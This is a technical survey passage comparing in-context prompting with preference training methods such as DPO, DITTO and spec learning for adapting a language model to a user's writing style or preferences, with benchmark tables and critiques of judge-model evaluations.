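From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model's first-answer score rose by 1.59 points, while the prompted base model's rose by 0.10. Developers had improved their tuning faster than URIAL's three examples could make up for. Few people now prompt a base model to get an assistant, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest, though it does show that a prompt can supply a style without tuning.

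### The same examples in a prompt and in training

Comparing a three-example prompt with an official chat model favours the chat model, which benefits from the developer's entire training budget. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran a fairer test, using the same question-and-answer examples either in the prompt or for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

On first answers, prompting and SFT did about equally well with Mistral-7B v0.2 up to 50 examples, and SFT did better beyond that. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best score. SFT always did better on follow-up questions. Adding more single-turn examples to the prompt made the follow-up answers worse, eventually worse than those of the base model with no examples.

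First-answer scores levelled off between 10 and 30 examples, though both models could fit dozens or more in their prompts. Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth URIAL example and kept the one with the highest MT-Bench score, which raised Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 to 7.61. On AlpacaEval, which they had not used to choose the example, the win rate rose only from 7.28% to 8.61%, and for Mistral the same procedure lowered it from 8.22% to 7.53%.

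This is the best evidence from that period on equal amounts of data, but it doesn't include DPO, so it can't show what either method would gain from rejected answers.

### Borrowing DPO's score for a prompt

Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, found a way to use DPO's mathematics without training. DPO's implicit reward measures how much more probable a response is under the trained model than under the reference model. They replaced the trained model with the same model given demonstrations $d$ in its prompt:

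$$S(y) = \log \pi(y \mid d, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The model writes three candidate responses with the demonstrations in the prompt, and software returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose Sam's demonstrations are brisk emails. With them in the prompt, Draft A has a log-probability of −30 and Draft B has −28, so the model still slightly favours Draft B, the formal one. Without them, the figures are −38 and −29. The demonstrations raised Draft A's log-probability by 8 and Draft B's by only 1, so the method picks Draft A. Subtracting the log-probability without demonstrations removes the advantage that stock phrases get from being common. In practice, Song and colleagues add up a response's token probabilities instead of multiplying them, so their score is related to DPO's implicit reward but is not the same quantity.

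They also tried two additions. One replaces the second term with the log-probability under a prompt of *rejected* examples, so that the score uses both halves of each preference pair. The other retrieves the demonstrations most similar to the request. A reward model scored the results on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Llama 2 chat supplied the good responses. Higher scores are better, but they have no natural scale.

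| Method | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrations, one answer | 18.9 | 55.2 | 63.8 |
| Two demonstrations, best of three by score | 25.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| The same, with both additions | 51.6 | 69.7 | 73.6 |
| SFT | 34.7 | 57.6 | 63.4 |
| DPO | 43.0 | 68.3 | 69.3 |

On all three models, DPO beat the plain few-shot prompt and the full method beat DPO. The full method retrieved its demonstrations from the whole dataset, however, so it was not learning from just two examples in the usual sense. It also generated three answers for each one it returned.

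An earlier version of the paper, *ICDPO* (Song, Fan and colleagues, 2024), has two further results that are less favourable to prompting. Selecting among the DPO model's own answers by the same kind of score raised its results to 48.1, 71.6 and 71.8, which removed most of the prompted method's lead and put DPO ahead on Llama 2. When GPT-3.5-turbo supplied the good responses, DPO scored 95.0 on Llama 2 and 86.6 on Mistral, against 63.4 and 65.9 for the full prompted method. Prompting led only on the oldest model, 42.9 to 30.9. The 2025 paper compares the prompted method with DPO using only the Llama 2 chat data.

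So the winner depended on who wrote the good responses. The size of DPO's lead is also a little suspicious, since the reward model gave GPT-3.5-turbo's own answers only 89.9. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on those answers probably wasn't better than GPT-3.5-turbo, and may instead have learned something that this reward model scores highly. Song and colleagues say that comparing their method with fine-tuning may not be entirely fair.

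### Twenty pairs as rules against a thousand pairs in training

Krishnan and colleagues ran the most direct test of prompting against DPO on a current kind of model, using Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and seven preference datasets. They call their method *spec learning*. For each dataset, they compiled a specification from 20 randomly chosen pairs and trained a DPO adapter on 1,000 pairs, or 900 for the smallest dataset. The DPO run used a beta of 0.1 and made three passes through the data, or roughly 190 updates.

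The finished specifications are paragraphs of 150 to 300 words that describe an ideal assistant. The one for Python code calls for the work of an expert developer, with no typos in names, keywords or operators. Language models rarely misspell keywords, but the specification includes this requirement because the dataset's rejected answers contain deliberately planted bugs.

All three versions of the model (with the specification, after DPO, and unchanged) answered 100 held-out requests from each dataset, or 44 from the smallest. The judge was GLM-5.1, which comes from a different model family from Qwen and from the models that wrote the rules. It compared each pair of answers three times, rotating their positions, and the majority verdict counted.

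| Dataset | Rules against unchanged model | DPO against unchanged model | Rules against DPO | 95% interval for rules against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Python code | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.65–0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66–0.82 |
| Secure code | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64–0.81 |
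| Therapy responses | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.53–0.84 |
| General helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48–0.67 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | |

The rules won three quarters of the comparisons with DPO while using a fiftieth of the data. Response length does not explain this, because correcting for it statistically changed no result for rules against DPO by more than four points.

Krishnan and colleagues think the method works where a few principles can sum up what people prefer. General helpfulness is the exception because it covers every kind of request, and no paragraph could list everything that makes an answer good. The specification for helpfulness was to be concise and skip apologies, and the resulting answers were barely better than the unchanged model's. DPO did better, perhaps because it doesn't require putting preferences into words.

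### Why the win rates do not add up

The averages in the table fit together badly. Against the unchanged model, rules and DPO did equally well, so one would expect them to be about level with each other. The Bradley–Terry model makes the expectation precise. On Stack Exchange, it predicts that the odds of the rules beating DPO are

$$\frac{0.66/0.34}{0.71/0.29} = 0.79$$

which is a win rate of 0.44. The observed figure was 0.83. Across the seven datasets the predictions average 0.49, far below the observed 0.75.

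One possible explanation is that a win rate counts how often an answer is better but ignores by how much. Suppose DPO slightly improves most answers, while the rules make large changes that usually help but sometimes hurt. Both would then beat the unchanged model about equally often. But DPO's answers would still resemble the unchanged model's, so the rules would beat DPO about as often as they beat the unchanged model. This explanation fits several of the rows, and if it is right, the rules had the larger effect.

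It doesn't fit the Stack Exchange results, though, where the rules beat DPO's answers much more often than they beat the unchanged model's, even though the judge had preferred DPO's answers to the unchanged model's. Inconsistent judging is a plausible cause. On 13% to 25% of requests, depending on the dataset, the three verdicts formed a cycle, such as rules over DPO, DPO over unchanged and unchanged over rules. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, which was the rate on the general helpfulness dataset.

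### A different judge

Krishnan and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B as the judge while finalising their pipeline's design, so two judges can be compared on the same setup, with rules that Gemma compiled from 20 pairs. The figures are win rates for rules against DPO.

| Dataset | Gemma 4 31B as judge | GLM-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Python code | 0.67 | 0.70 |
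| Common misconceptions | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Secure code | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Therapy responses | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| General helpfulness | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The judges pick the same winner on six datasets, though they differ on the margin. On general helpfulness they pick different winners. Gemma gives the rules a win rate of 0.29, while the other judge gives them 0.58. Any bias Gemma had towards its own work should have raised the rules' win rate, so its low figure is stronger evidence for DPO. That figure is also close to the 0.34 that the Bradley–Terry calculation predicts from the comparisons with the unchanged model. DPO therefore probably did better on this dataset, and the 0.58 is less trustworthy.

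GLM-5.1 had been only moderately good at recovering the choices recorded in the datasets, picking the chosen response in 14 of 20 mathematics pairs, 12 of 20 misconception pairs, 26 of 40 Stack Exchange pairs and 30 of 40 helpfulness pairs. A judge guessing at random would get 12 or more out of 20 right about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5, the main alternative, was better on misconceptions, at 16 of 20, but got only half the mathematics pairs right, so Krishnan and colleagues rejected it. The samples are too small for the calibration to show much about which judge is better.

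DPO could also be at a disadvantage if the judge disagrees with the labels. It trains on every label, including those that reflect unusual preferences, and a judge with more typical preferences will score the model lower for learning them. Rules that a language model has written and filtered may leave out unusual preferences and keep those that other language models share. Nobody has tested whether this happened here. If it did, part of the rules' lead would come from matching the judge's preferences more closely than the annotators'.

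### How evenly the two methods were matched

Krishnan and colleagues tuned the prompt much more than they tuned DPO. They tried six sample sizes, three rule-writing models, and ten combinations of ways to select pairs and word the specification, but they ran DPO with only one recipe.

The way a specification was written could by itself change which method won. With randomly selected pairs and Gemma as the judge, specifications written as a paragraph won 70% of comparisons with DPO on average over five datasets, while those written as a numbered list won 47%. On therapy responses, paragraphs won 60% and numbered lists won 11%. When the specification was a paragraph, the more elaborate ways of selecting pairs, such as taking those with the best chosen responses, gave worse results than random selection.

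The headline result also uses whichever rule-writing model did best against DPO on each dataset, which a user wouldn't know in advance. With the same rule writer throughout, the average falls only slightly, from 0.75 to between 0.69 and 0.71, and each of the three rule writers still won more than half of its comparisons on every dataset.

A bigger worry is that the quality of a single specification depends heavily on luck. On common misconceptions, Gemma gave the rules a win rate of 0.93 when they came from 20 pairs, 0.27 with 30 pairs and 0.75 with 40. These differences are much too large to come from the sample of test requests. Compiling again with slightly different pairs can apparently produce a much worse prompt. Someone in Sam's position should test a specification on a few requests before relying on it, and compile another if the results are poor.

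The DPO recipe was reasonable but probably not the strongest available. The pairs were fixed in advance and mostly unlike anything Qwen would write, and Lanchantin and colleagues got much larger gains from DPO when the model kept writing new pairs. Many users would have only a fixed set of 1,000 pairs, so this is a fair test of the simple version of DPO, but it doesn't show that prompting would beat DPO at its best.

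Krishnan and colleagues also didn't test a plain few-shot prompt containing a few chosen responses or the 20 pairs themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether compiling rules was worth the effort. A generic instruction would have been another useful comparison, because the Python specification opens by telling the model that it is an expert developer, which anyone could write without seeing the pairs.

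The choice of datasets is the main limitation for someone who cares about style. Five of the seven cover mathematics, code, technical questions or facts, where the better answer is usually the more correct one. The other two, general helpfulness and therapy responses, depend more on tone but gave the weakest evidence. General helpfulness was the one dataset where the judges disagreed. On therapy responses, GLM-5.1 returned no usable verdict for about 70% of comparisons, possibly because the subject was sensitive, so each of its win rates there is based on only 31 to 37 verdicts.

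### Comparisons that combine prompts and training

Much of the other recent work combines the two methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Less, Prompting More*, fine-tuned small models to use retrieved examples in their prompts. They report better results than SFT or DPO on translation and style transfer. Style transfer is close to what Sam wants, but the method changes both the weights and the prompt, so the results give little evidence about which change produced the improvement.

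*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) started much as a rule compiler does, by having a language model read a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible answers, and name 20 traits on which the answers differed, such as humour. It then learned from each user's choices how much that user cared about each trait. The resulting scores were used to rank new answers from the model, and the ranked answers became training data for SFT or DPO. This did best overall in a comparison with many other methods. However, the users were fictional. GPT-4o made all their choices, playing ten fantasy characters and eight readers with set tastes, so it is unsurprising that a short list of traits could capture them.

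*POPI* (2025) turns a user's preferences into a written summary, then compares prompting a model with that summary alone to also tuning the model. It needs only four or eight labelled pairs from each user, but it first trains on 20,000 samples from each dataset. A method can need very little data from each new user because a lot has already been collected from others, and the same caution applies to Han's nine demonstrations and Song and colleagues' two.

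Another option is to improve each answer after the model writes it, without changing the weights or the standing prompt. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025), a reward model scores a response, and the language model turns the score into written criticism and revises the response. This avoids a training run, but every request takes several rounds of writing, and the result can only be as good as the reward model's scoring.

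Human users may also rank the methods differently than judge models do. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people chose a model with information about them in its prompt less often than the same model without that information, and they preferred fine-tuned models to both.

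## Experiments with a single writer and a handful of examples

A writer may have a few of their own emails and no preference pairs. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to run DPO on so little data. The method, DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), uses the writer's texts as chosen responses and the model's attempts at the same tasks as rejected ones. The paper also tests prompts containing the same texts, so its experiments compare DPO with in-context learning on equal data.

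### How DITTO makes its own pairs

Suppose Sam supplies seven emails, each with the request it answers. DITTO begins with a short run of SFT on these emails, stopping before the model memorises them. The resulting model is the reference model for the rest of training. The model then writes ten emails for each of the seven requests, and pairing each one with Sam's email for that request gives 70 preference pairs. After ten DPO updates, the model writes 70 more emails, and the cycle repeats. With Shaikh and colleagues' settings, training takes four rounds and 40 updates.

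Each batch of about 24 pairs contains three kinds of comparison:

- In 70% of the pairs, Sam's email beats one by the current model.
- In 20%, Sam's email beats one from an earlier round.
- In 10%, a model-written email from a later round beats one from an earlier round.

These pairs are labelled without human judgement, on the assumptions that Sam's email is better than anything the model writes and that the model improves from round to round. The first assumption is reasonable when the aim is to sound like Sam. The second can fail, although Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually held. The comparisons between rounds lower the probability of the oldest attempts the most. Without these comparisons, training would lower the probability of everything except Sam's seven emails, which could encourage memorisation.

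Shaikh and colleagues also prove that the trained model can surpass the person it learned from. This happens whenever the best reachable model scores higher than the demonstrations, even after the penalty for leaving the reference model, and training ends closer to that best model than to the reference. The result can't apply if Sam's emails are already ideal. If the model did surpass him, DITTO would mislabel some of its pairs.

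### Twenty authors, seven texts each

The main benchmark used emails and essays that ten students wrote on controversial topics, and news articles by ten authors. Seven texts by each writer went into training or into the prompt. GPT-4 then compared two outputs with a real text by the writer and picked the one that more closely matched the writer. All fine-tuning used Mistral 7B Instruct, with a separate low-rank adapter for each writer.

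| Method | Students | News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO, Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| SFT, Mistral 7B | 56.8% | 73.9% | 65.3% |
| Few-shot prompt, GPT-4 | 63.9% | 53.7% | 58.8% |
| SPIN, Mistral 7B | 51.6% | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| Few-shot prompt, Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| No examples, GPT-4 | 31.9% | 19.4% | 25.6% |
| No examples, Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 18.1% | 22.7% |

Each figure is a method's win rate against the other six combined, so the two weakest methods raise the win rates of the other five. SPIN also trains a model against its own outputs, but its designers intended it for thousands of examples.

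DITTO led few-shot prompting of the same model by 33.5 percentage points. It led few-shot GPT-4 by an average of 18.3 points, with a lead of 28.8 on news but only 7.8 on student writing, where the difference was not statistically significant. Few-shot GPT-4 was the best method for three of the ten students. DITTO's win rate varied less among the students than SFT's, ranging from 58% to 82% compared with 18% to 86%.

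Instruction tuning does not fully explain the weak results for prompting. Shaikh and colleagues also gave the examples to the base version of Mistral, which has no assistant style to overcome, and it won only 9.4% of comparisons with DITTO. They suspect that a handful of texts is too few to teach a model both to follow requests and to write like a particular person.

GPT-4 was a fairly good judge of authorship. Given a student's real text and another student's text on the same topic, it picked the right one 81.8% of the time. It also picked the author's real text over its own zero-shot output 98.8% of the time, so it was not simply favouring its own writing.

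### Sixteen people judge emails written for them

Shaikh and colleagues then recruited 16 people through Twitter, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks. They supplied two emails for each of two tasks, often by heavily editing a GPT-4 draft, and the other two tasks were used for testing. Participants also wrote and revised their own prompts for GPT-4. Each then made 20 choices between outputs, 320 in total, without knowing which method had produced them.

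| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO, Mistral 7B | 68.8% |
| SFT, Mistral 7B | 55.5% |
| Few-shot prompt, GPT-4 | 51.6% |
| Participant's own prompt, GPT-4 | 46.9% |
| No examples, GPT-4 | 27.3% |

This is better evidence than the benchmark for someone like Sam, because the people who supplied the examples also judged the results. The prompts they wrote themselves did slightly worse than pasting in four examples, though many of them had experience with prompting. Few-shot GPT-4 used words such as "greatly" and "appreciate" more often than DITTO, and kept producing stock phrases like the opening of Sam's Draft B.

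The study does not separate the effect of the method from that of the model, since both trained methods used Mistral and all the prompts went to GPT-4. Some participants may have disliked GPT-4's style. But in the benchmark, prompting did even worse on Mistral than on GPT-4, so the choice of model probably doesn't account for DITTO's lead. The sample is also small, with 32 judgements for each pair of methods.

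### Four emails against 500 choices

One of the researchers wrote four emails and picked the email they preferred in each of 500 pairs generated by the unchanged Mistral model. Ordinary DPO on the 500 pairs performed far worse than DITTO trained on the four emails. DPO did better when the pairs came from a model that had already been through SFT on the four emails, but 500 pairs were still not enough to match DITTO.

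One email shows why. It was an invitation to a lab outing that began "We are gonna get some EYE SCREAM this weekend". Mistral would almost never write that, so it was not an option in any of the 500 choices, and the researcher could only pick the less unsuitable of two ordinary emails. Both training runs used the DPO loss, so the result shows that the kind of data matters independently of the training method.

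This test also qualifies the usual argument that comparing texts is easier than writing them. At 20 seconds per choice, 500 choices take nearly three hours, much longer than most people need to write four short emails. However, the test had a single annotator, who was also one of the study's authors and wrote in an eccentric style. Preference pairs would probably work better for someone whose taste is closer to what the model already writes.

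### What makes DITTO work, and what it costs

Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed parts of DITTO and measured the win rate on the student authors.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between rounds | 68.1% |
| No pairs that use earlier attempts against the person's text | 63.6% |
| All the model's attempts written before training | 57.3% |
| Reference model replaced every round | 45.8% |

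Generating new attempts during training made a large difference, as Lanchantin and colleagues also found. Replacing the reference model hurt performance most, probably because the penalty then no longer kept the model near its starting point.

Going from one round to four raised the win rate by a relative 31.5%, but results got worse after about six rounds, probably because of overfitting. Compared with training on one of the writer's texts, training on three gave a relative gain of 11.9% and training on seven gave 15.4%, so additional texts helped less and less. The benefit of adding examples to a prompt seems to level off similarly. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author in a prompt and got the best imitation with five.

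The more alike an author's texts were, the more DITTO tended to improve on the few-shot prompt, with a correlation of 0.42. Sam might therefore do better with separate adapters for client emails and birthday notes than with one trained on both.

Training on seven texts took 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for SFT, and much of that time was spent generating new attempts. Training also damaged other abilities. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 31% to 13% with one student's adapter. Some trained models refused to program, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Switching the adapter off for programming requests restored the original score. Shaikh and colleagues automated this by using the unmodified model to select which requests should use the adapter.

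### Newer models with better prompts

DITTO no longer outperformed prompting when a different model was prompted. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet with DITTO on Mistral 7B, using the same two datasets. GPT-4o was the judge, and the comparison included only the ten authors in each dataset whom GPT-4o could identify most reliably.

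Their own method, TICL, adapts DITTO's procedure to prompting. The model tries to write one of the author's texts, using the others as examples, then compares its draft with the real text and explains how the styles differ. If the draft doesn't match the author's style well enough, the draft and the explanation go into the prompt as an example of what to avoid. The figures are win rates against DITTO.

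| Prompt | GPT-4o, students | GPT-4o, news | Claude 3 Sonnet, students | Claude 3 Sonnet, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 9.0% | 21.0% | 12.0% | 54.0% |
| Few-shot | 42.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% | 86.5% |
| TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 91.5% |
| Automatically refined instruction | 3.0% | 13.5% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

A plain few-shot prompt beat DITTO in three of the four cases. Claude's news results are doubtful because it beat DITTO even without examples, and Cho and colleagues suspect that the articles were in its training data. Its student results are more convincing. The judge preferred the text Claude wrote with TICL to the student's real text 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for DITTO's text.

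Explanations accounted for most of TICL's gain. When Cho and colleagues removed them but kept the failed drafts, Claude's score fell from 54.5% to 46.0%, close to the 43.5% for a plain few-shot prompt. The finished prompts did not transfer between models. Against the students' real texts, GPT-4o scored 31.0% with its own prompt and 18.3% with Claude's.

The last row of the table shows a method that repeatedly rewrites an instruction and keeps the version with the best style score. The resulting instruction gave sensible advice about sentence structure and vocabulary but worked worse than no personalisation. Krishnan and colleagues' rules did much better against DPO, perhaps because a person's voice is harder to put into rules than the qualities of a good Python answer. The two methods also build their instructions differently, so the difference in results may have another cause.

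Cho and colleagues compared large prompted models with a small trained one, so they did not test whether prompting beats DITTO on the same model. Sam may face the same choice, though, if he can prompt a strong closed model but train only a small open one. TICL worked poorly on Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini because the models copied the style of the drafts labelled as bad.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on a current frontier model. DITTO is still in use; for example, *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) includes it for experiments with little data.

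Two studies each compare training with prompting on a single newer, small model, though neither uses DITTO. *InterviewSim* (2026) trained an SFT adapter on Qwen3-8B for each of 100 people, using about 1,375 of each person's interview answers. Compared with a prompt containing 100 answers, training raised a measure of similarity to the person's personality from 74.8% to 77.8%, but also the rate of factual contradictions from 13.8% to 16.6%. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned preferences such as "concise" or "casual" from a handful of interactions. A judge model sometimes rated it above the same model with the wanted style stated in its prompt.

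### Does the imitation really resemble the author?

The high scores for prompting depend on judge models. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) compared a judge model's verdicts with those of LUAR, a network trained on Reddit posts to recognise whether texts share an author. Qwen 3 32B imitated 50 bloggers using five sample posts, a written style profile, or sample posts alongside other bloggers' posts marked as styles to avoid. On LUAR's similarity scale, two sets of posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756, and posts by different bloggers averaged 0.626. The imitations scored between 0.494 and 0.508, barely above the 0.484 for text written with no information about the blogger.

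By this measure, a random stranger writes more like the blogger than the prompted model does. The prompts had an effect, since LUAR usually matched imitations of the same person. But all the imitations were still far more similar to one another than to any human writing.

The judge model gave a different result. It checked the texts for five traits it had picked out from each blogger's posts. Text written from a style profile had 54.2% of the traits, while the bloggers' real posts had 42.7%. Sawant attributes this to writing a profile and picking out traits being nearly the same task, so the profile prepares the model for the test. Across all 1,000 outputs, the judge's trait scores had almost no correlation with LUAR's.

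LUAR's scores may depend on features that no reader would notice, so a low score doesn't mean Sam would dislike the emails. Sawant suggests that closing the gap probably requires training, but didn't test any fine-tuned models.

The study also found that the judge attributed even unpersonalised output to the blogger 50% of the time when the prompt included the first sentence of the blogger's real post, compared with 22% when the prompt was a neutral summary. The news prompts in Shaikh and colleagues' benchmark included the opening of the real article. Every method received the same opening, so this probably affected their ranking less than it affected how closely the outputs seemed to match the authors' writing.

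### Training on a longer personal history

If Sam has hundreds of old emails, he has other options. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, train an adapter on one user's texts and then compare the personalised model with a general one as it writes. The method, CoPe, scores each possible next token $t$ by

$$\log \pi_{\text{user}}(t) - \alpha \log \pi_{\text{general}}(t)$$

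and picks the highest, ignoring tokens that the personalised model considers very unlikely. Suppose Sam's model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.5 and "Hi" 0.4, while the general model gives them 0.7 and 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, "Dear" scores −0.59 and "Hi" scores −0.23, so the email starts with "Hi". The score works like DPO's implicit reward, applied one token at a time.

CoPe also uses DPO during training. The user's text is the chosen response, and the rejected one is whichever of three model-written texts has the lowest implicit reward. Bu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on five tasks, such as writing reviews and headlines, for the 100 users with the longest histories. Average overlap with the user's real text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.169 for the unchanged model, 0.184 with retrieved history in the prompt, and 0.230 for CoPe. A model fine-tuned only on other users' texts scored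 0.214, so most of CoPe's advantage over prompting came from learning the tasks and a smaller part from adapting to the individual user.

DPO can also make personal writing worse. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, use the term "personalization divergence" for training that keeps improving on its preference pairs while the output moves away from what the user wants. They trained Llama 2 7B on four similar tasks, with the user's text as the chosen response and a random output from the base model as the rejected one. Average word overlap with the user's real text fell from 0.335 after SFT to 0.268 after DPO.

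Their remedy is to choose pairs more carefully. The model writes ten candidates, and software scores each possible pair by

$$\sigma(-\hat{z})\,\big[q(y_a) - q(y_b)\big]$$

where $q$ is a candidate's overlap with the user's real text and $\hat{z}$ is the current DPO margin. The best pair has a large difference in quality that the model has not yet learned. Jin and colleagues derive this rule by estimating how much a DPO update on the pair would raise the average of $q$, assuming that the gradients for the two texts are nearly perpendicular and about equally large. Both halves of the pair are now the model's own writing, and the user's text serves only to measure them. This raised the average overlap to 0.399. However, they selected the pairs with the same kind of measure that they used to test the result, so readers might notice a smaller improvement.

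Differences in training may explain why plain DPO failed for Jin and colleagues while DITTO succeeded. Jin and colleagues made five passes over the training data with a learning rate of 0.00005, 50 times DITTO's, and their rejected texts did not change as the model learned. Bu and colleagues, who got a small benefit from DPO, used a tenth of Jin and colleagues' rate and at most two passes. Excessive training, along with poorly chosen pairs, may therefore have caused much of the damage.

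### Training a model to learn from preferences in its prompt

Preference training can also improve in-context learning itself. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, add a user's earlier choices $H$ to the prompt during DPO:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w, H) - s_\theta(y_l, H)\big), \qquad s_\theta(y, H) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

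The training data come from groups of users with different tastes, so the same response can be chosen for one group and rejected for another. The model can lower its loss only by using $H$ to infer which group the user belongs to. After training, it adapts to a new user from the prompt alone. Lau and colleagues tested the idea only in a simulation with three groups and four possible answers.

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to Llama 3.2 3B, using more than a million preferences that language models had generated for fictional users. In the largest test, they wrote 1,500 personas, and a judge model compared the resulting model's answers for each persona with the unchanged model's answers.

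| Method | Win rate against the unchanged model |
|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt with the user's pairs | 63.2% |
| IPO training without information about the user | 72.4% |
| FSPO with the user's pairs | 82.6% |
| FSPO that first writes a description of the user | 90.3% |
| Unchanged model with the true persona in its prompt | 90.9% |

Training clearly helped the model use the pairs, but some of the gain over few-shot prompting came from general improvement, since training without user information also did better than the prompt. The last row shows that the unchanged model could already personalise its answers when it had an accurate description, so the difficult part was inferring that description from a few choices. Four choices between two answers can distinguish at most $2^4 = 16$ kinds of user, and eight can distinguish 256, so the model has to infer the rest from what it learned about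 other users.

Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO with 50 real people, who first labelled some pairs and then compared answers to 11 new questions. The participants preferred FSPO's answers to the unchanged model's 68.2% of the time and to an SFT model's 72.3% of the time. Neither comparison model had information about the participants, so the study does not show whether people would prefer FSPO to an ordinary few-shot prompt containing the same pairs.

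## Experiments that vary the amount and source of preference data

Jin and colleagues improved DPO's results by changing which pairs it trained on. Larger studies have also kept the training method fixed and varied the data to find out how many pairs DPO needs, which pairs help most and how much it matters who labelled them. Most of these studies measure general ability or chat quality with benchmarks and judge models, so they provide better evidence about how much data DPO needs than about whose preferences it learns.

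### Good chosen responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* compares the effects of chosen and rejected responses. The starting model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whose only post-training was SFT. The researchers collected five responses to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained the starting model on different pairings of these responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

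| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5% |
| Best | Third | 34.2% |
| Best | Second | 33.6% |
| Second | Worst | 30.9% |
| Third | Worst | 26.7% |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8% |

Making the rejected response much better lowered the score by about 3 points, while making the chosen response much worse lowered it by almost 11. In another test, keeping the chosen responses the same and widening the quality gap with worse rejected ones raised the score by only 0.8 points in one case and 1.4 in another.

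The paper also derives a formula that helps to explain the difference. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two halves of each pair are independent, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Replacing one kind of bad response with another mainly changes this ratio for texts that are rare among the chosen responses, and those texts were already unlikely. Changing the chosen responses changes which texts become more likely.

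If DPO's gains come mostly from the chosen responses, SFT on those responses alone should do nearly as well. SFT scored 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for DPO that paired the same chosen responses with new ones from the current model. In Olmo 3, SFT on the chosen responses made the model worse, though that model had already trained on better text.

DITTO also pairs fixed texts with new attempts, yet it clearly beat SFT. According to the paper's analysis, this kind of training is approximately SFT plus a penalty for diverging from the reference model. The penalty probably matters more with seven texts, which a model can quickly memorise, than with 41,633. DITTO's comparisons between rounds may also have helped.

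Sam would therefore benefit more from making sure that each pair contains a draft he really likes than from finding a worse draft to put beside it.

### Pairs that are almost ties

In about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, the ratings that determined which response was chosen differ by less than one point. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided the dataset into three groups by the size of this difference and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Models trained on pairs with smaller differences did worse.

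This result seems to conflict with the small effect of the quality gap in the previous experiment. But pairs with a large difference also tend to have better chosen responses, and sorting by the difference does not separate its effect from that of the better responses. Labels on near-ties are probably also less reliable, since a judge could easily reverse them on a second reading.

Near-ties can still be useful as demonstrations. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on the clearer pairs, then SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 closest pairs. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 14.4%, up from 9.4% with ordinary DPO, but the score on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a judge model, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. When they moved about 30,000 pairs to SFT instead, the AlpacaEval score fell to 3.8%, roughly where the model had started. The method therefore needs careful tuning and is not clearly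 better overall.

### Spending a labelling budget

A model can write drafts far more cheaply than people can compare them, so it makes sense to generate many and label only the most informative. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts this way. The model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, usually five, and a reward model estimates the probability $p_{ij}$ that response $i$ would beat response $j$. The *preference variance* of the prompt is

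$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(p_{ij} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

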